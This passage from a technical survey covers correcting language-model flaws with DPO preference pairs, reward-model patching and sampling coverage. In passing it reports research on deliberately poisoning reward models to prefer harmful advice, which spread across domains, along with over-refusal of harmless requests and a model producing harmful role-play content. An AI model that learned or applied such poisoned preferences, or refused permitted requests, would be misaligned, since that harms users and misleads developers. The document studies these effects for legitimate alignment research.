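Taking all the chosen answers from one model and all the rejected ones from another is convenient but risky, because a model can meet the training objective by learning to tell the two sources apart. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared such data with pairs from a varied pool of models, using the same prompts and underlying quality gap. The accuracy of the trained model's implicit reward in ranking the pairs differed by about 27% between the two settings. The researchers attribute this to features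 of the source models that are unrelated to quality.

Developers can often get the good answer in a pair from the flawed model itself instead of from another writer. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals the model gave when prompted by a system prompt, and used the model's own for its safety pairs.

### Pairs from automatic checks

When a program can detect the flaw, labeling takes very little effort. Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja used this approach in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) to correct GaMS, a 9-billion-parameter Slovene model. When it translated long English articles, GaMS sometimes answered in the wrong language, stopped partway through, or opened with a label such as "Slovene translation:". The researchers suspected that it stopped early because its earlier training had included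 only single-sentence translations.

They had GaMS and another model, EuroLLM, translate about 100,000 Wikipedia and news articles, and built roughly 35,000 pairs in four ways:

- If a language detector found that only one translation was in Slovene, that one became the chosen answer (22% of pairs).
- If one translation was complete and the other was less than half as long as the source text, the complete one was chosen (3%).
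- For unwanted labels, they took a clean translation as the chosen answer and added a label to the front of it to make the rejected one (20%).
- If neither translation had an obvious error, they used COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, and kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.05 (55%).

On new Wikipedia and news articles, the share of translations with a language or truncation error fell from 13% to 0.8%, compared with 1.4% for EuroLLM. Language errors fell from 9.5% to 0.6% and truncation from 3.5% to 0.2%, although only about a thousand pairs dealt with truncation. Among articles that every model translated without such errors, the average COMET score rose from 0.698 to 0.735. Gains were much smaller on a public benchmark of single sentences, where these errors were rarer to begin with.

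This is a large improvement on the flaws the pairs targeted. But the comparison was with the untrained GaMS and with EuroLLM, so it doesn't separate the effect of the targeted pairs from that of the COMET pairs. The test articles also resembled the training articles, and the same kinds of checks were used to build the pairs and to measure the errors. Unfortunately, the published error rates leave out the unwanted labels, whose pairs had the cleanest design. The two answers in each of those pairs differ only in the label, while in the language pairs the good translation probably came from EuroLLM most of the time.

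Automatic checks can also locate a failure within a longer task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training an agent to operate web pages, using a checker that passes or fails each action. If the agent sets a ticket's priority to "low" when the user asked for "high", only that action is wrong. The developers look for two attempts that reached the same page and then took different actions, and pair the action that passed with the one that failed. Comparing whole attempts would also penalize the correct steps before the mistake.

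### A success with 280 pairs, and a failure

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, corrected a flaw with far less data. When a user keeps rejecting its answers, Google's Gemma-3-27B often produces text that resembles distress, from harsh self-criticism to strings of sad emoticons. The researchers gave the model impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told it its answers were wrong. To get calm answers, they added reassuring sentences to the prompts, kept only the answers that another language model scored 0 or 1 out of 10 for frustration, and then removed the reassurance from the prompts. They paired 280 frustrated answers with calm ones to the same puzzle at the same point in the conversation.

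One training pass through these pairs cut the share of highly frustrated answers from 35% to 0.3% across all tests, including tests with ordinary questions instead of puzzles. Scores on mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks did not fall. However, when the researchers made the model continue an answer that was already extremely frustrated, 38% of the continuations were still highly frustrated.

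The labels were far from perfect. One calm answer, with a frustration score of 0, includes the words "I feel terrible". Two thirds of the rejected answers scored only 3, so the model learned to avoid extreme outbursts mostly from mild examples. Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm answers and 500 general examples did not reduce frustration, and it made the answers much longer. That run used different data and settings, so this isn't a clean comparison with DPO. Still, supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answers to show the model what to avoid.

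By contrast, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to correct a small Brazilian Portuguese model that complied with harmful requests. In one attempt, each pair had a good refusal as the preferred response and the model's own harmful answer as the rejected one. By the end of training, the model ranked almost every pair correctly, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

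A DPO margin has no maximum, although Menezes and colleagues describe the final margin of about 1.03 as perfect. With $\beta = 0.1$, that margin means training raised the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful answer by only about 10 nats, which may be too little to overcome the model's original preference for the harmful answer. The researchers offer a compatible explanation, that the training metric compares two complete stored answers, while the model's behavior depends on the first words it generates.

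Supervised fine-tuning on refusals did work for the next version of the Portuguese model, which refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests. DPO may have worked better on Gemma because Gemma already gave calm answers much of the time, while the Portuguese model almost never refused. This explanation fits the finding of Tu and colleagues that DPO mostly strengthens behavior a model already has. If the good answer is extremely rare, it may be better to teach it with supervised fine-tuning first.

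Menezes and colleagues also tested how much general data to mix in, though with supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. With 10% general data, the model refused 32.4% of harmless requests, and with 50% it refused 5.9%. It refused every harmful test request when the general share was 30% or less, and between 87.5% and 93.8% of them at higher shares. They recommend about 40% general data. The tests included only 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests, so that figure is a rough guide at best.

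### Hints and reverse pairs

Training on targeted pairs can change a model's behavior more broadly than intended. Suppose a user asks for two bullet points and the model writes three good ones. That answer should be marked as rejected, but a model that trains on many such pairs may learn to avoid three bullet points even when a user wants them, because it uses the same weights for all prompts.

In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct for each of 2,000 prompts whose instructions a program could check. They picked out near misses, which followed at least half of the instructions but not all. A stronger model then wrote a hint for each one, explaining which instructions the answer broke, what to change and what to keep. The smaller model used the hint to rewrite its answer. If the new version followed every instruction,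 it became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one. This produced 1,443 pairs.

They then added reverse pairs, in which the chosen and rejected answers swap roles under a new prompt. In one example, the model had to name the country with the world's largest clock, in Ukrainian and with several formatting rules, but it named the largest country instead. The stronger model wrote a new prompt asking for the largest country, which made the original answer the chosen one. Most cases were simpler and involved formatting or required words. The researchers excluded answers that were false, unsafe or incomplete, and kept 282 reverse pairs after a further check.

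The table compares the starting model with two models after 100 training steps, one trained on the corrections alone and one on the corrections plus the reverse pairs. The first four rows and the airline test are scores out of 100.

| Test | Start | Corrections only | With reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 33.6 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.2 | 87.4 | 90.3 |
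| Multi-IF, first turn of conversation | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.5 |
| Airline customer service | 36.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
| Average length on IFBench (tokens) | 1,584 | 5,920 | 2,565 |

The corrections alone barely improved the skill they targeted. They also made answers nearly four times as long and hurt performance later in conversations. Adding the reverse pairs removed most of this damage.

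Wang and colleagues tested whether any extra pairs would have had the same effect. They measured how often each model's implicit reward correctly ranked the original answer first under the new prompt. This rate was 6.8% after training on corrections alone and 62.3% after adding the reverse pairs. Adding 282 duplicate corrections instead left it at 6.8%, and adding reverse pairs with prompts made by mechanically altering the broken instructions raised it to only 32.9%. So the content of the new prompts matters, at least for ranking.

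The pattern is less clear for behavior. When the researchers shuffled the new prompts so they no longer matched the answers, the third-turn score still recovered from 66.1 to 68.3. Some of the benefit apparently comes from any pairs that push the model in the other direction.

Over three training runs with different random seeds, the advantage of reverse pairs on IFEval was about one point, not the three in the table. The model trained on corrections alone had also scored 36.2 on IFBench after 60 steps, higher than the model with reverse pairs, but its later-turn scores had already dropped by then. The main reason to use reverse pairs is therefore that they limit side effects. Adding too many can hurt, since raising the proportion from about 20 to 30 per 100 corrections lowered the IFBench score to 32.8, below where the model started.

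### Repairing distilled models

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model can lose some of the larger one's truthfulness or moral judgment. A developer who wants to fix this may not have the original training data to mix in with the new pairs. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses unrelated public text as a substitute.

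Their method isn't DPO, but it learns from the same kind of pairs. The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the good answer and for giving it better odds than the bad one. Instead of training for many steps, they make a single adjustment to the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

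The matrix $G$ measures how much the model's predictions on the public text would change if the weights moved in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the update in directions that would change those predictions a lot. The constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

The researchers tested the method on distilled GPT-2 and Qwen models with 120 million to 1.2 billion parameters. A log-odds score of the models' preference for good answers over bad ones improved by 5.3% to 8.6% for moral judgment and 1.6% to 6.1% for truthfulness. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.56% and sometimes fell.

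Percentages of a log-odds score are hard to interpret. For the largest GPT-2 model, the truthfulness score fell from 6.29 to 5.99, where lower is better. If the score is the log-odds of the false answer against the true one, as seems likely, the odds fell from about 540:1 to 400:1, and the model still strongly favors the false answer. Shubham and colleagues did not test the answers the repaired models write. They argue for their method on the grounds that DPO might damage abilities the small model inherited, but they did not test this by running DPO on the same pairs. They compared the repaired models only with the unrepaired ones.

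## The case for keeping a separate preference model

Suppose a developer has 500 preference pairs that show when a shop's AI assistant should give a short answer. The developer can train the assistant on them directly with DPO. Alternatively, the developer can train a separate reward model on the pairs, use it to label the assistant's answers to 50,000 customer questions, and then run DPO on those labels. Supporters of the second approach say the developer can inspect the reward model before it affects any customer, correct it once, and reuse it to label any number of samples.

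Most iterative DPO already depends on a separate preference model, such as a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. If the preference model caused the flaw, a developer who relabels the assistant's own answers has to change the preference model anyway. The choice between patching it and collecting new pairs is therefore often a matter of degree, since the developer can use new pairs to train the assistant, the preference model or both.

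### Inspecting and patching a judge

A judge's bias passes into the model that trains on its labels. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a DPO run on 240 pairs, in about two thirds of which the judge had chosen the shorter answer. After training, the model's answers had a median length of 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. The developers could have found this bias before training by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

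One way to correct a bias in a reward model is to train it on pairs that isolate the bias. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses two kinds of pairs. To make the first kind, a language model rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one respect that should matter and leaves the rest unchanged. To make the second, the developer matches two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie. These ties train a reward model that favors bullet points not to reward them when the content is irrelevant.

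Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct a reward model without any training. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with a stylistic feature, such as length, bold text or exclamation marks. When the model scores an answer, they set each of these neurons to its median activity, so the neurons can no longer affect the ranking. This changes less than 2% of all neurons.

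They then used two patched reward models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to pick the best and worst of five stored answers to each of 60,000 prompts. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with the smaller reward model and 39.5% with the larger one. Without the patch, the win rates were 37.5% and 37.8%. Labels from an unpatched reward model with 70 billion parameters gave 40.6%.

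However, the patch barely affected length, one of the biases it targeted. With the smaller reward model, the trained Llama's answers averaged 2,193 characters before the patch and 2,201 after. A much simpler fix, subtracting a small amount from the reward for every character, cut the average to 1,571. It also lowered the ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%, although the length-corrected rate rose to 44.5%. For the wordy shop assistant, the simple penalty looks like the better choice. Still, the experiment shows how easily a developer can try several patches, because the same stored answers only need new scores.

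### Offline and iterative DPO from the same labels

Supporters also claim that a separate preference model makes better use of a developer's existing labels. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested this directly.

Iterative DPO usually does better than offline DPO, even when both start from the same data. This is puzzling because of the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that processing a dataset cannot add information about whatever the data measure. If a reward model learns only from a fixed set of labels, its judgments of new answers contain no more information about people's preferences than the labels did.

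The inequality limits how much information the labels contain, but methods can still differ in how well they use it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that an explicit model uses it better than an implicit reward does. To check this, they needed to know the true preferences, so they built an artificial judge:

1. They took single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with about 4,700 prompts for training.
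2. They trained a "golden" reward model based on Mistral-7B and relabeled the pairs with it. Its preferences counted as the truth, and it also scored the final answers.
3. They took Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and first trained them to imitate the preferred answers.
4. From the same starting model and the same labeled pairs, they ran offline DPO and also trained an explicit preference model.
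5. For iterative DPO, they ran three rounds, each on a third of the prompts. The current model wrote eight answers per prompt, the explicit model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained on them.

Iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both model sizes. The explicit preference model also estimated the golden model's preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. When both were used to pick the best and worst of 2 to 16 newly generated answers, the explicit model was more accurate every time.

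### How DP3O uses the judge without new samples

If the explicit model is the source of the advantage, offline training should benefit from it too. Zhang and colleagues propose a method called Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), which trains an explicit model on the stored pairs and then has it estimate, for each of those pairs, the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen answer really is better. DPO treats every label as certain. DP3O replaces that certainty with a target

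$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. If $m$ is the margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -q \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO, which puts no limit on the margin. With a lower $\alpha$, DP3O's loss is smallest at a finite margin, where $\sigma(\beta m) = q$, and this target margin grows with the explicit model's confidence in the label. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0$, the target margin is about 8.5 nats if the explicit model is 70% sure of a label and about 46 nats if it is 99% sure. The larger margin would be enough to overturn a bad answer's 30-nat lead under the reference model.

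On the larger Pythia model, training took 0.92 hours with offline DPO, 1.55 with DP3O and 2.67 with iterative DPO, so DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each method's answers beat the starting model's answers and the dataset's chosen answers. The average of the two rates was 63.3% for offline DPO, 68.0% for DP3O and 72.7% for iterative DPO. DP3O closed only about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, although the researchers call its performance comparable to that of iterative DPO.

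The method also produced small gains over offline DPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with the UltraFeedback dataset. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama.

### Judge or fresh samples?

Iterative DPO adds both an explicit judge and fresh samples, as do the online methods that Tang and colleagues tested, so comparing it with offline DPO doesn't by itself show that the judge causes the difference in results. An appendix to the study helps to separate the effects by including two more versions of iterative DPO, one in which the implicit reward judges the samples and one in which the explicit model supplies probabilities, as in DP3O. The table combines them with the earlier results.

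| Source of the preference signal | Stored answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| No separate model | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| Explicit model, best against worst | not tested | 72.7 |
| Explicit model, probabilities | 68.0 | 74.3 |

Fresh samples added 3.5 points without an explicit preference model and 6.3 points with its probabilities. Using those probabilities added 4.7 points on stored answers and 7.5 on fresh ones. The explicit model therefore matters, but fresh samples contribute a similar amount, and the two work better together than either does alone. The claim that the explicit model is the key to iterative DPO's success is stronger than these results support.

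The golden model may also have biased the test toward the explicit model, because both are reward models that give each answer a single score. Real preferences needn't take that form. Zhang and colleagues ran another test in which a language model's judgments served as the ground truth. The explicit model still predicted 82.4% of preferences correctly, compared with 68.3% for a small language model trained as a judge and 52.2% for one that was only given instructions. This test didn't measure whether the explicit model would still be more accurate than DPO's implicit reward.

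Relying on a judge also has a drawback when the original labels are bad. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO scored 54.4%, ahead of offline DPO at 49.1% but behind DP3O at 59.6%. With 45% flipped, which is close to random, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO and DP3O stayed near 40%. By then, its answers beat the starting model's only 17% of the time. In each round, it had trained on the answers that a nearly useless judge rated most extreme, treating the labels as certain.

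### Why implicit rewards generalize worse

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared a separately trained reward model with the implicit reward model that DPO produces. Both were trained on the same preference data, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They were about equally accurate on new pairs from the same dataset. On pairs from other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, with an average lead of 3% and a maximum of 7%. It also did better when only the source of the answers changed. This matters for iterative DPO, because the judge has to rate answers from a model that changes every round.

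The difference carried over to training. Gemma-2B had a 10.1% win rate on AlpacaEval after offline DPO. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit judge and 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin and colleagues provide an explanation. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the whole answer, a list of numbers that reflects much of its meaning. If only the final layer trains, one step on a pair changes the reward of some new answer in proportion to

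$$\big\langle h(y_{\text{new}}),\; h(y_c) - h(y_r)\big\rangle$$

where $h(y)$ is the representation of an answer together with its prompt. The new answer gains reward if its representation resembles the chosen answer's more than the rejected one's, even if they have no words in common. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so the effect also depends on which tokens the answers share. A training step can lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the chosen one but uses different words.

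To show this, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. That is far below chance, so training had pushed their scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction. This is an extreme case, because there were only four answers of each kind, but it suggests what could go wrong if the delivery assistant judged its own answers. After learning to prefer "should arrive on Tuesday", it might give a low score to "we expect it on Tuesday".

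The advantage of explicit models depends on how similar the new data is to their training data. After training on UltraFeedback, they correctly ranked 75.2% of new pairs from that dataset, compared with 64.6% for implicit rewards. When the answers were paraphrased or translated, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, which differ much more from the training data, explicit models ranked 62.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 72.0% for implicit rewards. An explicit model therefore looks like a good choice for relabeling new answers to familiar kinds of questions, but the choice is less clear when the flaw is in a subject that its training data barely covered.

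Razin and colleagues also rule out the common explanation that implicit rewards are weaker because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. The implicit reward identified valid routes in 99.3% of new cases, but the model never wrote one. This is consistent with the Portuguese model, which ranked refusals correctly but never refused.

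Implicit rewards may also fit labeling errors more readily than explicit ones. When Zhang and colleagues assigned labels at random, DPO fit them almost perfectly within three passes through the data, while the explicit model stayed at chance. They attribute this to the output layer, which has about 2,000 weights in the explicit model and 103 million in the implicit one. Since the rest of the network has more than a billion weights, an explicit model could presumably memorize random labels too if the whole network trained for long enough. The result still favors the explicit model for an ordinary training run.

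### Letting the model judge itself

The alternative to a separate judge is to have the DPO-trained model rank its own answers, using the implicit reward it already defines. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* with DICE, a form of iterative DPO that uses the implicit reward to pick the best and worst of 16 answers to each prompt.

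Used alone, the implicit reward strongly favored long answers. On average, the chosen answers were 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. DICE therefore subtracts a penalty for length, set so that the two sides have about the same average length. It also replays pairs from the original preference dataset, so that the model doesn't train only on its own judgments. (The researchers call these human preference data, but the dataset was UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4.)

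Two rounds raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr-7B and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama-3-8B model. Most of Zephyr's first-round gain depended on the length penalty. One round reached 13.3% with neither the penalty nor replay, 18.9% with the penalty alone, and 19.0% with both. Replay mattered more over two rounds, where an equal mix of old and new pairs worked best. Going beyond three rounds brought no steady improvement.

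DICE also provides the best evidence against the explicit model. The paper compares several judges with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of the model's own answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, and an explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed on 62.4%. However, the pairs came from the DICE training set, which consists of the answers that the implicit reward had rated highest and lowest after the length correction. The implicit reward differs most between these answers, so the comparison probably favors it more than a random sample would.

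Self-judging has a more basic problem as a way to correct flaws, because the implicit reward favors whatever flaws DPO taught the model. If the shop assistant learned to ramble, another round will reinforce the rambling. The length penalty worked because the researchers knew about the bias toward long answers and added a correction from outside the model. A developer would need a similar correction for every other flaw, and it is hard to write a formula that penalizes flattery or invented sources.

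Models can also judge their own answers by grading them in words. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of these grades are wrong. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions after flipping labels until they agreed with GPT-5's 72.1% of the time. After the first update, one run kept the changing model as judge, and another used a judge with fixed weights. By the third round, answer quality had fallen by a further 12.8 percentage points with self-judging and 0.1 points with the fixed judge. When initial agreement was only 17%, the further drops were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Bad labels damaged the self-judging model's judgment as well as its answers, so the next round's labels were worse.

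*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the chosen and rejected answers become more alike over successive rounds, until the DPO gradient nearly vanishes. An outside judge may not prevent this, because both answers still come from the same model, but it does stop the model's errors from corrupting the standard used to rank later answers.

### When a patch to the judge spreads

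The main objection to this approach is that the effects of patching a reward model may not be confined to the targeted flaw either. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two leading open reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. In every pair, they labeled plausible but harmful advice as the better answer. They tested the models on new pairs from eight domains, including law, sports and home safety.

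Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer. After training on medical pairs alone, it preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of cases across the seven other domains. After training on financial pairs, the figure was 97.3%. The effect varied by domain. Medical training reversed every home safety comparison but only 55% of those about relationships. The effect was also weaker on broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

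The researchers caused this harm deliberately by choosing labels that contradicted what the reward model had learned. The experiment doesn't show that a sensible correction would reverse the model's preferences elsewhere. They also didn't train a language model with the altered reward model to see whether the harm carried over.

The comparison with DPO is still worrying for supporters of a separate preference model. Puri and Prakash used DPO to train the language models that the reward models were built from, with the same 1,000 pairs. The table shows how often each model preferred harmful answers across all eight domains after training on the medical pairs.

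| Base model | Language model before DPO | Language model after DPO | Reward model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.5% | 30.0% | 91.5% |

The measures differ because the reward models gave scores, while the researchers compared the probabilities the language models assigned to the stored answers. But the gap is large, especially for Qwen. The DPO-trained Llama also gave no misaligned answers in 800 responses to open-ended questions, so its changed rankings hardly affected what it wrote there. The sensitivity that helps an explicit model apply a lesson to new wording may also help a bad lesson spread. A good correction might spread just as readily, but this study didn't test one.

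A control run was closer to an ordinary patch. Both answers in each medical pair gave sound advice, and the politer one was marked as preferred. After training on these pairs, the Llama-based reward model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs, up from zero, and in 22% of the medical ones. The researchers suggest that this happened because the politer answers were also vaguer and more reassuring, as harmful answers tended to be. Training on this harmless preference for politeness also cut the average gap in reward between sound and harmful answers from 37 points to 3.

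A standard test could easily miss such a change. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, the two harmful versions of the Llama-based model lost only about 5 points and still scored higher than the unaltered Qwen-based model. Their safety scores fell by 6.6 and 11.0 points, which is some warning but would hardly suggest that they now preferred harmful advice in most of the test pairs. A developer who patches a judge should therefore test it on subjects far from the patch, and check the size of its margins as well as its accuracy, before using it to label thousands of new pairs.

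## Whether the new pairs reach the flawed behavior

Even an accurate judge can't correct a flaw if none of the pairs it labels contrast a flawed response with a good one. The developer's prompts may not trigger the flaw, or the model may respond to each prompt so consistently that the samples are all bad or all good. A collection of single questions would miss the flaw in Phi-3.5-MoE, which refused direct requests but produced harmful content in role-play over several messages. Taking more samples per question wouldn't help, because only a longer conversation brings out the flaw. If the collection does include the right prompts, the developer can estimate the number of useful pairs with simple arithmetic.

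### How many mixed pairs sampling produces

Suppose each answer shows the flaw with probability $p$, whatever the prompt. Two samples form a mixed pair, one flawed and one good, with probability $2p(1-p)$. Eight samples include at least one of each with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. The table gives the expected numbers for 10,000 prompts.

| Answers that show the flaw | Mixed pairs from two samples | Prompts with a mixed pair among eight samples |
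|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 9,922 |
| 10% or 90% | 1,800 | 5,695 |
| 1% or 99% | 198 | 773 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 20 | 80 |

For rare flaws, drawing eight samples per prompt instead of two gives about four times as many mixed pairs but takes four times as much sampling. Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs to correct Gemma's outbursts. Collecting that many mixed pairs with two samples per prompt would take about 14,000 prompts if 1% of answers show the flaw, and 140,000 if 0.1% do. An automatic check could handle that many answers, but human judges would struggle to.

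These figures are also optimistic, because flaws tend to cluster in particular prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) find in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the few prompts most likely to elicit a behavior often account for much of the risk. For a given average rate of flawed answers, sampling produces the most mixed pairs when every prompt is equally likely to elicit the flaw. The recipe assistant's flaw also appears in 1% of all answers, but only allergy questions elicit it. Two samples per prompt therefore produce the 100 mixed pairs calculated earlier instead of 198, and eight samples produce 198 instead of 773.

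Clustering helps a developer who knows where the flaw is. Two sampled responses to an allergy question form a mixed pair half the time, so 560 such questions would be enough for 280 mixed pairs.

Jones and colleagues describe a method that a developer could also use to estimate how many prompts to collect before finding one that regularly triggers the flaw. They measure the probability that each prompt in a small set elicits a behavior, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend it to predict the highest value in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. But the method assumes that the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones, so it can't predict how the model would respond to kinds of prompts missing from the original set.

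### When the good answer is rare

The table is symmetrical, so a flaw in 99% of answers gives as few mixed pairs as a flaw in 1%. The two cases need different remedies, though. A developer dealing with a rare flaw has plenty of good answers and needs prompts that bring out bad ones, but when nearly every answer is flawed, there are almost no good answers to prefer.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much the starting probability matters. They used reinforcement learning rather than DPO, but both depend on sampling in the same way. They rewarded models only for producing one exact movie quote, and repeated the experiment after supervised fine-tuning that made the quote more common. The table shows how often each model produced the quote before and after reinforcement learning.

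| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The smaller models could learn the quote, since they did so after fine-tuning, but their original versions didn't produce it often enough to learn from it. This supports the earlier suggestion that the Portuguese model, which almost never refused, needed supervised fine-tuning before DPO.

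Partial credit can also help. On one competition mathematics problem, Clay and colleagues raised a model's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2% by rewarding only the correct final answer, and to 92.2% by also rewarding five intermediate results. This was an ideal case, because they knew the solution in advance. A DPO judge can give partial credit by ranking two flawed answers. If a model always invents a source when it doesn't know one, the judge could prefer an answer that expresses doubt about the source to one that presents it as certain.

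DPO can even raise the probability of an answer that appears in no pair. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) gives an example with three equally likely answers, where the middle one's features lie halfway between those of the other two. Suppose the shop assistant's three possible answers are one line, two paragraphs and four paragraphs long, and every pair prefers two paragraphs to four. Each update raises the score of the one-line answer, lowers that of the longest and leaves the middle one unchanged. Once the outer scores have each moved by one nat, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, from shortest to longest. The two-paragraph answer has become less likely, but only because probability has shifted to the better, one-line answer. This is less likely to work when the good answer differs in kind, not just in degree, from the answers in the pairs.

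### What coverage means

Researchers define coverage in several ways. The simplest definition, from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, is the expected number of samples needed to get a best answer, averaged over all prompts. For each prompt, this number is one divided by the probability of a best answer. A lower average means better coverage. If a model gives a best answer half the time on half of the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, the coverage value is $(2 + 100)/2 = 51$. The probability that $N$ samples contain no best answer is at most the coverage value divided by $N$.

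Song and colleagues instead compare the reference model with the models that training might produce. They look for a number $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

Global coverage requires this for every possible model $\pi$. Since a model could put all its probability on a single answer, the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires this only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

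"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" proves that offline methods like DPO need global coverage to guarantee a good result, while reinforcement learning with a separate reward model needs only local coverage. The paper's counterexample has three possible answers, one of which the reference model never gives. Suppose the delivery assistant's reference model says either "should arrive on Tuesday" or "will definitely arrive on Tuesday", but never refuses to discuss dates. DPO learns the implicit rewards of these two answers almost perfectly, but both are too low by 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, each answer then has only $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of its ideal probability. Since probabilities must sum to one, the missing 9.5% goes to refusals. The DPO loss is unaffected, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The KL divergence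 from the reference model is infinite, because the trained model now gives an answer that the reference never does.

A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty is finite and can be small. If the reference model refused with probability $e^{-30}$, the new refusals would add about 2.6 nats to the KL divergence. With $\beta = 0.1$, this would lower the training objective by only about 0.26. But the assistant would still refuse almost one customer in ten, which is what matters in practice.

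Local coverage is still hard to achieve. The proof for reinforcement learning covers every model within $2R/\beta$ nats of the reference, where $R$ is the largest reward the reward model can give. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 20 nats, which would include a model that always gives an answer whose reference probability is $e^{-20}$. The ratio for that answer is about 485 million, so $C$ must be at least that large. The guarantee for reinforcement learning is never worse than the one for DPO, but both may reveal little about a real model.

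In Song and colleagues' version of online reinforcement learning, the reward model learns from the original pairs and scores new samples, but nobody labels new pairs. They leave methods that collect new labels to future work. Their theorem therefore mainly supports keeping a separate reward model whose scores are limited, and sampling from the trained model to check how far it has moved, rather than collecting new pairs.

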